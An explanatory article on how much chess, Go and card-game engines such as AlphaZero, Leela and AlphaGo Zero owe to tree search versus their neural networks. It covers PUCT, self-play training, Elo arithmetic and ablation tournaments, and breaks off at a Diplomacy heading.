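# How much of a game engine's strength comes from search and how much from its neural network

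## How a game engine combines a neural network with a search

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. For decades the strongest chess engines relied on search. They generated millions of positions that could follow from the current one, then worked backwards to choose a move. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Both combine a search with a large neural network that learns from games the engine plays against itself. Leela Chess Zero (usually called Leela or Lc0), an open-source chess engine that volunteers started in 2018, uses the same design.

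Researchers can fairly easily change either the network or the search while keeping the other fixed. They can let the network choose a move without any search, give the search more or less time, or use a different network with the same search. Experiments like these, which remove or restrict one part of a system and measure the change in performance, are called ablations. They are the main evidence on how much each part contributes to an engine's strength.

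### The policy head and the value head

The network takes a position as input and returns two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the result of the game from that position. Each head is a small group of final layers, and both take their input from a much larger set of shared layers. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used separate networks for these two tasks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged them into one for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero and Leela kept this design.

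In AlphaZero the value is a single number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2026). The engine subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get one number on the same scale, so a position with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss has the value +0.3. The Leela network in their study has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. It also has a third head that predicts how many moves remain in the game, and the search can use this prediction to favour quicker wins.

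An evaluation passes a position through these layers once. The program generates no future positions during this pass, though the layers themselves may represent later moves.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both of the network's outputs to explore future positions. It builds a tree that starts at the current position and branches with each possible move. Older programs judged a new position by playing the game out from there with fast, partly random moves, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo". AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and judges new positions with the value head alone.

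The search consists of simulations, each of which starts at the root and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The policy head's probabilities become the "priors" of the new position's moves, and the engine averages the value into the record of every move that led there. It flips the value's sign at each step back up the path, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If a simulation reaches checkmate, stalemate or a draw by rule, Leela scores the position exactly, without the network.

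At every position on the way down, the engine follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is one of its legal moves. P(s,a) is the move's prior from the policy head. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and Σ N(s,b) is the sum of those counts over all legal moves b. Q(s,a) is the average value those simulations returned, from the point of view of the player who makes the move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Programmers call this rule PUCT, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page expands as "Predictor + UCT". UCT is an older rule that had no learned prior.

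The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. So the policy head largely determines where the first simulations go, and the averaged values determine where most of the later ones go.

A small example shows how the two terms combine. Suppose that c = 1 and that the position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For simplicity, each move returns the same value each time a simulation visits it: −0.2 for A, +0.3 for B and 0 for C. An unvisited move has Q = 0, and the square root counts as 1 on the first step, when there are no visits yet.

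| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Visits afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.17 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | 1, 4, 0 |

The first simulation goes to A because A has the highest prior. It returns a value of −0.2, so on the second simulation A scores −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, and B overtakes it. After five simulations, A has one visit, B has four and the third move has none. When the search ends, the engine plays the most visited move, which is B, although the policy head alone would have chosen A. The priors stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from the value head's estimates of later positions.

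The policy head still determines which moves the search examines at all. If the search in the same example continues, A gets its second visit on the eighth simulation, while C, with its prior of 0.1, gets its first only on the eighteenth. A search of 15 simulations would therefore never examine C, even if it were the winning move.

In a real search, Q changes because each new visit to a move usually reaches a new position deeper in the tree and adds its value to the average. Engines also differ in the value they give unvisited moves. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero and the chess baseline in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) both start them at Q = 0, while Leela uses a separate starting value, known as first-play urgency. Leela also lets c grow slowly with the number of visits.

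### How self-play trains the network

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both began with random weights, so their first games were close to random play. Each engine plays against itself and runs a search before every move, using 1,600 simulations in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. For each position, it stores the share of root visits that went to each move, which trains the policy head, and the game's final result, which trains the value head. In the example above, the policy head gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and its training target would be the search's visit shares of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The adjusted network then guides the search in later games, which produces better targets for further training.

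Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible in this form, apart from a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term is the squared error between the game's result, z, and the value head's estimate, v. In the second term, π(a) is move a's share of the search's visits, and p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move. This term is smallest when p matches π.

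To vary the training games, the engine adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play and, for at least part of the game, picks moves with probability proportional to their visit counts. It does neither in competition. A network that plays a match without search has still learned from the results of searches, which makes it harder to credit its strength to the network alone.

### Alpha-beta search and Stockfish

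Stockfish, the chess engine that studies often use as an opponent or yardstick, uses alpha-beta search. This method assumes the best play by both sides, skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move, and passes the value of the best line up the tree unchanged, whereas MCTS takes an average. Since 2020, a small neural network has scored the positions at the ends of those lines. The network runs fast on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again.

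When AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, before Stockfish had a neural network, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a large network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas alpha-beta carries the biggest error up to the root. They offer this as a possible reason for AlphaZero's success but do not measure its effect separately.

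### The conditions that experiments compare

Studies of engines like AlphaZero and Leela mostly choose among four ways of playing.

- In policy-only play the engine evaluates the current position once and plays the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. Silver and colleagues entered the "raw" network of AlphaGo Zero in a tournament on these terms, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports games by Leela's BT4 network under the same restriction.
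- In value-only play the engine tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position with the value head and picks the best. Because the opponent is then the player to move, the best position is the one with the lowest value for the opponent.
- With a few hundred simulations the engine runs a real but brief tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, gave AlphaZero and Leela 400 simulations for each move.
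- Tournament budgets let the engine search for seconds or minutes. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had one minute for each move. At 80,000 positions a second that comes to nearly five million positions, some 12,000 times as many as a search of 400 simulations.

An experiment that compares policy-only play with 400 simulations measures what a short search adds, and the result may not hold for the engine that enters tournaments. Researchers keep searches short for practical reasons. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Leela searches 1,500 nodes for each move (a node is roughly equivalent to a simulation in AlphaZero). More nodes would have made it significantly stronger, but the limit allowed more games and still left it well above human level.

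The effect of the search budget also depends on whether it is set in simulations or seconds. A larger network takes longer over each evaluation, so it completes fewer simulations in a fixed time. Two networks given equal time therefore compete on speed as well as the quality of their outputs, whereas with equal simulations only quality matters. Even a stated number of simulations only approximates the size of the search. AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move it has just played and reuses it at the next turn, so a new search rarely starts from nothing. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, the Leela that scored positions was stronger than the Leela that played, despite having the same settings, because repeated evaluations of one position reused stored results and amounted to a larger search.

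### What "no search" can mean

Some papers use "no search" for both policy-only and value-only play, but value-only play involves a search one move deep. The engine uses the rules of the game to generate every position one move ahead, then compares them before choosing. This takes about 30 network evaluations in an average chess position and 362 on an empty Go board, while policy-only play takes one. Ruoss and colleagues write that the policy-only and value-only versions of AlphaZero and Leela "perform no additional search", which is true if search means MCTS.

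*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that Leela plays worse when it chooses moves with the policy head alone than when it uses the value head to compare all possible moves. The value-head method also looks one move ahead and takes about 30 times as much computation, so the difference in strength can't be attributed to the choice of head or the look-ahead alone.

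The main chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained are an intermediate case. They take a position and a candidate move and estimate the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network once for every legal move, so it again needs about 30 evaluations, but it never generates the position that follows. Any prediction of the move's consequences has to happen inside the network. Readers can judge how much search a "searchless" engine does by counting the evaluations it makes for each move and checking whether any of them are of future positions.

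### Reading a difference in Elo

Most of the experiments report playing strength as an Elo rating, a relative scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. Over 100 games that is 64 points, which could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or ten points for every one that the opponent scores. At 700 points the figure is 0.98, and the weaker player can expect fewer than two points from 100 games.

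Both DeepMind papers print the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of ten. In that version, a 200-point lead would give an expected score of 62%. But the AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which is close to the 76% given by the formula above, so its ratings can be read in the usual way.

Ratings are meaningful only as differences between players rated together. Adding 500 points to every rating in a tournament would not change the predicted scores, so researchers set the overall level by assigning one or more players a known rating. Large gaps are harder to measure than small ones. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, each pair of agents played 400 games. The weaker agent would score about seven points at a gap of 700 rating points and just over one at a gap of 1,000, so a single lucky draw would shift the estimate noticeably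 unless results against opponents of intermediate strength helped to constrain it.

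## Chess networks with the search removed

Ruoss and colleagues ran the most direct test in chess, a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. Two versions played without search (policy-only and value-only), and the third used 400 simulations per move. The other five entrants were three networks the researchers had trained and two versions of Stockfish 16. Every pair played 400 games, for a total of 22,000, and the BayesElo program calculated the ratings that best fit all the results.

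AlphaZero used a network from 2020 with 27.6 million parameters, trained on 44 million games of self-play. Leela used T82, the largest network on its official website at the time. For policy-only play, the researchers capped the search at one node. For value-only play, they ran a one-node search on the position after every legal move. The games began from a range of standard openings, because engines that always play their top choice would otherwise tend to repeat the same game.

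| | AlphaZero | Leela (T82) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-only | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value-only | 1992 | 2418 |
| 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |
| Drop from 400 simulations to policy-only | 693 | 566 |
| Drop from 400 simulations to value-only | 478 | 440 |

The drops are far larger than the margins of error on the six ratings, which range from 16 to 25 Elo points. The Elo formula predicts that in 100 games against AlphaZero with 400 simulations, policy-only AlphaZero would score about 1.8 points and value-only AlphaZero about 6. The corresponding figures for Leela are 3.7 and 7.4. Actual results between any two versions may have differed somewhat from these predictions.

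Leela led AlphaZero in every condition, by 515 points in policy-only play and 388 with search, so the weaker network gained more from the same number of simulations. Value-only Leela finished 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The two engines differ in network size, training and details of the search, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a better network can make up for most of the benefit of a short search.

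T82 is probably a transformer, a design in which every square can draw on information from every other. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and Sandmann and colleagues both studied T82 and describe it as a transformer with 15 layers that represents each square with 768 numbers. Ruoss and colleagues, probably by mistake, describe it as a convolutional network (the older type, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares) with matching dimensions of 15 blocks and 768 filters.

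### What the drop includes

Policy-only and value-only play both remove the search and also ignore one of the network's heads. The 566 points that Leela lost in policy-only play therefore include whatever the value head was contributing, and the tournament had no condition that used both heads without a tree search.

The number of evaluations alone doesn't explain the drop. Going from policy-only to value-only play increased evaluations 30-fold and gained Leela 126 points. Going from there to 400 simulations, only about a 13-fold increase, gained another 440. AlphaZero shows the same pattern, with gains of 215 and then 478. Value-only play evaluates even obviously bad moves and never examines replies, whereas MCTS concentrates on a few moves and follows them deeper.

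Ruoss and colleagues also timed the agents on 1,000 opening positions. Leela took about 4 milliseconds per move in policy-only play, 117 in value-only play and 116 with 400 simulations. The 400-simulation search therefore took no longer than value-only play and was 440 points stronger. The timing is somewhat unfair to value-only play, because the program evaluated the legal moves one at a time, and evaluating them together would probably have been much faster.

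### The drop at larger search budgets

A search of 400 simulations is very short by the standards of competitive engines. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, ran an older Leela network on recent graphics cards at about 20,000 simulations a second, so 400 simulations would take a fiftieth of a second. More simulations make the searching engine stronger but don't affect policy-only play, so the drop from removing search grows with the number of simulations. Search therefore probably contributes more in a tournament than Ruoss and colleagues measured.

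In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured this growth with a single network. It has 6.32 million parameters, which is very small for a chess network, and it learned through self-play from random weights in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. Braun played it against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, two from each of 50 openings with colours swapped. The ratings are based on a published calibration of the limited versions of Stockfish.

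| Simulations per move | Rating | Drop when the search is removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy-only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 1,456 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The largest budget took an estimated five seconds or less per move. Braun needed a series of opponents because a direct match would have been useless. At a gap of 1,593 points, the policy-only version could expect to score about one point in 9,600 games.

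If the network's strength rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget between 100 and 1,000 simulations, its drop at 400 would be about 1,080 points. An experiment that stopped at 400 would therefore have measured only about two-thirds of the drop at 100,000.

These numbers don't predict how much strength Leela would lose without search. A small network trained for 2.5 days probably makes many more errors that a search can correct than T82 does, which may explain its much larger drop. Calibration also adds some error to the ratings. Policy-only play was rated 1,717 against a second, stronger version of Stockfish, instead of 1,658. That 59-point difference is small compared with a drop of well over 1,000, but it would matter in a comparison of two networks of similar strength.

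### Searchless Leela networks after T82

Monroe and colleagues ran a similar tournament with a more recent network. Their Chessformer is a transformer designed around the chessboard, and Leela-CF is a 191-million-parameter version they built for Leela. They compared it with Leela-CNN, an older convolutional network of about the same size that Leela had used in tournaments. Each pair of agents played 200 games without tree search. To fix the rating scale, they gave the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues the same rating as before, 2299.

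| Network | Condition | Rating | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Policy-only | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF | Value-only | 2466 | 152 |
| Leela-CNN | Policy-only | 2096 | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN | Value-only | 2168 | 249 |

The last column shows how many arithmetic operations the network performs to choose one move. For value-only play, Monroe and colleagues multiplied the operations in one evaluation by 20, which they call a conservative estimate of the number of legal moves. If they had multiplied by 30, the number of moves Ruoss and colleagues assume, the figure for Leela-CF's value-only play would be about 228 billion operations.

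Leela-CF gained 92 points from at least 20 times as much computation, and Leela-CNN gained 72. Each rating has a margin of error of 36 to 40 points, so the exact gains are uncertain. Value-only play was stronger by 72 to 215 points in every network that either tournament tested both ways. Lc0 (2024), the team that develops Leela, used the same two procedures on chess puzzles and estimated the typical advantage at about 150 points.

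A better network improved play more than looking one move ahead did. Policy-only Leela-CF, which doesn't look ahead, was 206 points stronger than value-only Leela-CNN, which does, while using about 3% as much computation.

Leela-CNN, which has a depth of 40 and 512 filters, is a different network from T82, although Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional too. Leela scored 2858 using T82 with 400 simulations, and T82's rating fell by 566 points without search. Subtracting Leela-CNN's policy-only rating of 2096 from 2858 would give a drop of 762 points, but that would compare two different networks.

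The Leela team had already published its own policy-only comparison in *Transformer Progress* (2024), which gives the strength of four successive transformers relative to T78, the team's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per evaluation (billions) | Policy-only rating relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
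| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

T78 and BT4 match Leela-CNN and Leela-CF in parameter count and computation per evaluation, so they are probably the same two networks. If so, the two groups' measurements of the difference in policy-only play agree well, at 270 points for Lc0 and 278 for Monroe and colleagues.

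Most of this improvement came from changes in design. In a convolutional network, information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, whereas a transformer can connect the two squares directly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) argues that such long-range connections matter much more in chess than in Go. BT1 was still only about as strong as T78, but it needed less than half the computation. BT2 was smaller than BT1 but 110 points stronger. Its changes included smolgen, a component that uses the whole position to adjust how strongly each square draws on the others. BT4 was roughly twice the size of BT3 and 91 points stronger.

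The change of network improved the full engine less than it improved policy-only play. Leela-CF was a little over 100 points stronger than Leela-CNN with search and equal thinking time, and 278 points stronger without search. Removing search must therefore lower Leela-CF's rating less than Leela-CNN's, and the difference is about 170 points if the two scales are comparable. Leela and AlphaZero showed the same pattern. The rating scale may explain part of the effect, since strong engines draw many of their games and draws pull ratings together. But the most likely explanation is that a better policy head already finds many of the moves that a weaker one finds only with search.

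### Training a network to play without search

Some of the drop in strength could come from the network's training rather than from the loss of search. The policy head was trained on search results to guide further searches, not to play alone. A network trained to play without search might lose much less.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two mismatches between the training and searchless play. The policy head is trained to predict visit shares, which are only a rough guide to the single best move for a player that can't search. The training positions also come from games between searching engines. A policy-only player makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, for which its training may have prepared it less well.

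To address both problems, Miłosz and colleagues took the Chessformer network that the Leela project had released and trained it further on the results of self-play games in which neither side searched. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping moves to which the original had given a substantial probability, because without a penalty the self-play collapsed onto a single line of play. After about 2,000 training steps, the network's policy-only strength equaled or slightly exceeded the original's.

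This is some evidence against the objection. If poor preparation accounted for several hundred points, direct practice should have recovered more of them. However, the training run was short and the penalty kept the network close to its starting point, so a longer run or a weaker penalty might do better. A comparison network fine-tuned only on puzzles solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points, so fine-tuning can change playing strength by a large amount.

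The study's results also suggest why even a short search helps so much. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. In these cases, a search only has to find that the first choice is worse, which may take few simulations when both moves have a high prior. The 71% figure may be different in ordinary play, because puzzles are unusual positions with one clearly winning move.

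### Policy-only play on Lichess and against people

Ruoss and colleagues also entered the three versions of Leela on Lichess, a public chess website, where they played almost entirely against other programs. Policy-only Leela reached a rating of 2224, value-only Leela 2318, and Leela with 400 simulations 2620. The policy-only and value-only versions were therefore 396 and 302 points below the version with 400 simulations, compared with 566 and 440 points in the tournament. The Lichess ratings are rough because each version played only 37 to 46 games there, far fewer than in the tournament.

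*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that LazyBot, another policy-only Leela account on the same site, reached a rating of more than 2600 in both blitz and rapid games. Its network is slightly smaller than T82 and probably somewhat weaker, but its rating was nearly 400 points higher than that of policy-only T82 and about level with that of T82 running 400 simulations.

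The opponents probably account for much of the difference. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated nearly 600 points higher against humans than against programs, and the same could happen to any account that plays mostly people. LazyBot's rating shows that a policy head alone can beat most human players online at fast time limits. It can't be used to estimate how much Leela would gain by searching, because no searching version played the same opponents.

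There is little evidence from games against people outside Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that policy-only BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. A player 200 points stronger than that opponent would win five in a row at most about a quarter of the time, so the result suggests that BT4 was the better player but gives little indication of how much better. Miłosz and colleagues point out that no searchless network of this kind has been tested at the long time limits of classical chess, and they prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster".

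### Where searchless networks now stand

Ratings from the tournaments by Ruoss and colleagues and by Monroe and colleagues can be compared with some confidence, because three agents played in both. One of them sets the rating scale. The other two are the smaller networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained. One was rated 2025 in the first tournament and 2044 in the second, and the other was rated 2259 and then 2257.

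On that common scale, value-only Leela-CF (2466) plays about as well without search as an AlphaZero engine from 2020 does with a short search of 400 simulations (2470). Policy-only Leela-CF (2374) is about 100 points weaker. Leela-CF has about seven times as many parameters as that AlphaZero network, so this compares their strength, not their efficiency.

Leela-CF without search is still weaker than Leela with a short search. Leela with T82 and 400 simulations is rated 2858, which is 484 points above policy-only Leela-CF and 392 above value-only Leela-CF. By the Elo formula, the policy-only version should score about 6 points in 100 games against it, and the value-only version about 9.

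Monroe and colleagues used search with Leela-CF only in separate matches against Leela-CNN, so their results don't directly show how much strength Leela-CF loses without it. Leela-CF is stronger than T82 when neither uses search, and it is probably at least as strong when both use 400 simulations. If so, Leela-CF would lose about 480 points or more by going from 400 simulations to policy-only play, and it would lose even more from the search budgets that engines use in tournaments.

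## Go, poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy with the search removed

Removing the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating in Go by about three times as much as it lowered AlphaZero's in chess. In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with search and without it, using only the network's policy to choose moves. The full program reached a rating of 5,185 and the network alone reached 3,055. That is a drop of 2,130 points, compared with 693 for AlphaZero in the chess tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. However, the two experiments gave the engines very different amounts of search, so the difference between Go and chess explains only part of the gap.

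### AlphaGo Zero without its search

The network in this tournament had 40 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a connection that skips past them. It had trained for about 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. The full program had five seconds for each move. During self-play, a search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so the program could probably run 10,000 to 20,000 simulations per move, depending on how much the network's size slowed the search.

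Three earlier versions of AlphaGo, all of which use search, also took part. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. The last column of the table gives the score that the Elo formula predicts for each player in 100 games against the player one row below.

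| Player | Rating | Gap to the next player | Predicted points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 | 89 | 37 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 595 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1,119 | 0.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 327 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero, full program | 5,185 | – | – |

At a gap of 2,130 Elo points, the bare network should win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. If the full program spent five seconds on each of 100 moves per game, one machine would need more than three years to play that many games. As with Braun's chess network, the gap therefore has to be estimated from games against opponents of intermediate strength.

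The largest step in that chain, the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, is also the least certain. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, for example, beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, which is unlikely if the gap between them is below about 600 points but unsurprising at 1,000 or 1,500. The top step, from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, is more certain. In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to 363 points and is close to the 327 from the faster tournament.

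Programs that mostly play closely related programs can also get inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from earlier work and added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They write that AlphaGo's ratings would have been unrealistically high without the human games.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this kind of inflation in a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. The team rated successive versions of one network by playing each version against the one before it, first at intervals of 50,000 training steps and then 25,000. The same networks got higher ratings with the shorter intervals. A rating built this way rises whenever a version beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older opponents. When the team instead rated the versions from a tournament in which they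 all played each other, the ratings showed a loss of skill partway through training that had not appeared in the earlier ratings. AlphaGo Zero's tournament had far fewer steps, and it had fixed points at the lower end, so the inflation was probably smaller. Still, the 2,130 points could easily be wrong by a few hundred.

The gap between Go and chess narrows when the search budgets are similar. Braun's small chess network lost 1,456 points without its search of 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero lost more, even though its network was much larger and better trained, which in chess tends to make the drop smaller. So the drop does seem to be larger in Go, but by much less than the threefold difference suggests.

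The bare network was also only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. After two years of improvements to DeepMind's networks, a single evaluation was nearly as good as a full search with the older ones. But Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, take the gap of about 2,000 points in the same tournament as a hint that training the policy better can't easily replace search. The tournament included only one network without search, so it can't show whether the gap shrinks as the policy improves, as it did in chess.

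### Later Go engines

ELF OpenGo gives a second estimate of what search adds in Go. A prototype using about 80,000 simulations per move won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Tian and colleagues then had the final network, which has 20 residual blocks, play itself with one side allowed twice as many simulations as the other, over a range from 800 to 25,600.

Doubling the search helped White more than Black. With the doubled search, White won 80% to 90% of its games, which is worth about 250 to 400 Elo points. Black won 55% to 75%, worth about 35 to 200 Elo points, and this advantage almost disappeared at the largest search budgets. White receives 7.5 extra points in Go as compensation for moving second, and Tian and colleagues suggest that this bonus makes it harder for Black to win once both sides play very well.

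Playing a network against itself may also bias the result, because the side with more simulations examines every line that its opponent has examined. The team therefore repeated the experiment with two different networks, the prototype and the final one, and again found a gain of roughly 200 points per doubling.

At that rate, 2,130 points would take between 10 and 11 doublings, or an increase from one simulation to about 1,600. AlphaGo Zero probably went through 13 or 14 doublings in its five seconds, so it gained an average of about 150 or 160 points per doubling. The two results agree reasonably well, given that ELF OpenGo's figure comes from searches of at least 800 simulations and the first few simulations may add more or less strength than later ones.

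KataGo, a later open-source engine, is stronger than ELF OpenGo when both search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with each engine taking nine seconds per move, a lead of 81 Elo points, plus or minus 36. The match tested the complete engines, so it doesn't show how strong KataGo's policy head is on its own.

Informal estimates put the largest public Go networks, playing from the policy alone, at around 4 to 6 amateur dan, somewhat below professional strength. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the 3,055 rating of AlphaGo Zero's bare network, since AlphaGo Fan was only slightly stronger and had beaten a professional champion. One possible explanation is that the bare network was rated against other programs, and humans may be better at finding the weaknesses of a player that can't check its moves.

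### How search works in poker

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, so an engine can generate the next position from the rules and evaluate it. In poker, the value of a bet depends partly on which cards the other players think the bettor might hold. That depends on how the bettor would have played with different cards. A poker program therefore has to search over strategies for a range of possible hands.

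Pluribus, which plays no-limit Texas hold'em against several opponents at once, starts from a "blueprint", a complete strategy computed in advance. During a hand, it estimates which cards each player is likely to hold and searches a limited distance ahead for a better strategy than the blueprint. Past that limit, it assumes that every player follows one of a few blueprint strategies, according to *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019). Without search, such a program would be left with the blueprint, which has the same role as the policy head in AlphaGo Zero.

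Pluribus chooses its strategy with a method called regret matching, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, later adapted to another game. In each round, every player in the simulation picks an action at random according to its current probabilities. The program then works out how each of a player's actions would have done against the others' choices, and updates that action's "regret":

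new R(a) = old R(a) + v(a) − Σ π(b) v(b)

Here v(a) is the reward for action a against the other players' actions, and the sum is the player's average reward under its current probabilities π. An action's regret grows when it would have earned more than this average. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, giving zero probability to actions with negative regret. For example, regrets of 3, 1 and −2 become probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

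In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This isn't guaranteed with more players, although Pluribus used the method successfully.

Lerer and colleagues write that search was key to reaching professional level in poker, citing Libratus and Pluribus, which beat top professionals. This is good evidence that successful poker programs have relied on search, but it isn't an ablation. It doesn't show how much money per hand either program would have won with its blueprint strategy alone, so there is no poker figure to compare with the drops in chess and Go.

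### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players share a score of at most 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and must work out what they hold from a limited number of hints. A good team needs conventions, since a hint can imply more than its literal meaning.

Lerer and colleagues developed a search for Hanabi called SPARTA. In its simplest form, one player searches while the others follow a blueprint, a strategy that everyone knows. The searching player tracks the probability of each hand it could be holding. It updates these probabilities whenever a partner acts, because the partner would have acted differently if the searching player held some of those hands.

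For each legal move, the player samples possible hands from the list, plays the game out to the end with everyone following the blueprint, and averages the final scores. It then makes the move with the highest average. The search is only one move deep, like value-only play in chess, but it scores moves with simulated games instead of a value head.

If two players searched independently, each would misread the other's moves by assuming they came from the blueprint. Lerer and colleagues found that independent searching worked poorly. In their second version, all players repeat the searching player's calculation for every hand that player might have held, using the same random numbers, so they can interpret the chosen move correctly.

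There can be nearly 10 million such possibilities early in a two-player game, so the players delay this calculation until later hints have ruled out most of the possibilities. A player who can't yet interpret an earlier move follows the blueprint. With a limit of 10,000 possibilities, the players could still search on 86% of turns.

Lerer and colleagues prove that SPARTA's search can't lower the team's expected score below the blueprint's, except by an error that shrinks as the number of simulated games grows. Given this guarantee, the experiments only had to measure how much search helped. In two-player Hanabi, SPARTA averaged 24.61 points, up from the previous record of 24.08.

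The gain of 0.53 is more than half of the 0.92 points that separated the previous record from a perfect score. Some of the gain may come from a better blueprint, because 24.08 was the score of an earlier program and not necessarily that of the same blueprint without search. The earlier program and the blueprint are probably closely related, because Lerer and colleagues credit the previous record to a learning method called the Simplified Action Decoder, and *Learned Belief Search* (2021) says SPARTA's blueprint came from the same method.

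*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a search that retrains the blueprint network for the current situation before each move and can look several moves ahead. Over 2,000 games in each condition, it did better than SPARTA in ordinary Hanabi, and its advantage was clearer in a harder variant with fewer hints. The paper suggests that the ordinary game's blueprint was already so strong that extra search could add little.

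This program took 88 seconds per move to look three moves ahead. Extending the team version of SPARTA to two moves would have meant comparing about 20²⁰ joint strategies, too many for any computer. Deep search takes much more computation in Hanabi than in chess, which is one reason the Hanabi results are weak evidence of what a thorough search would add.

### Diplomacy

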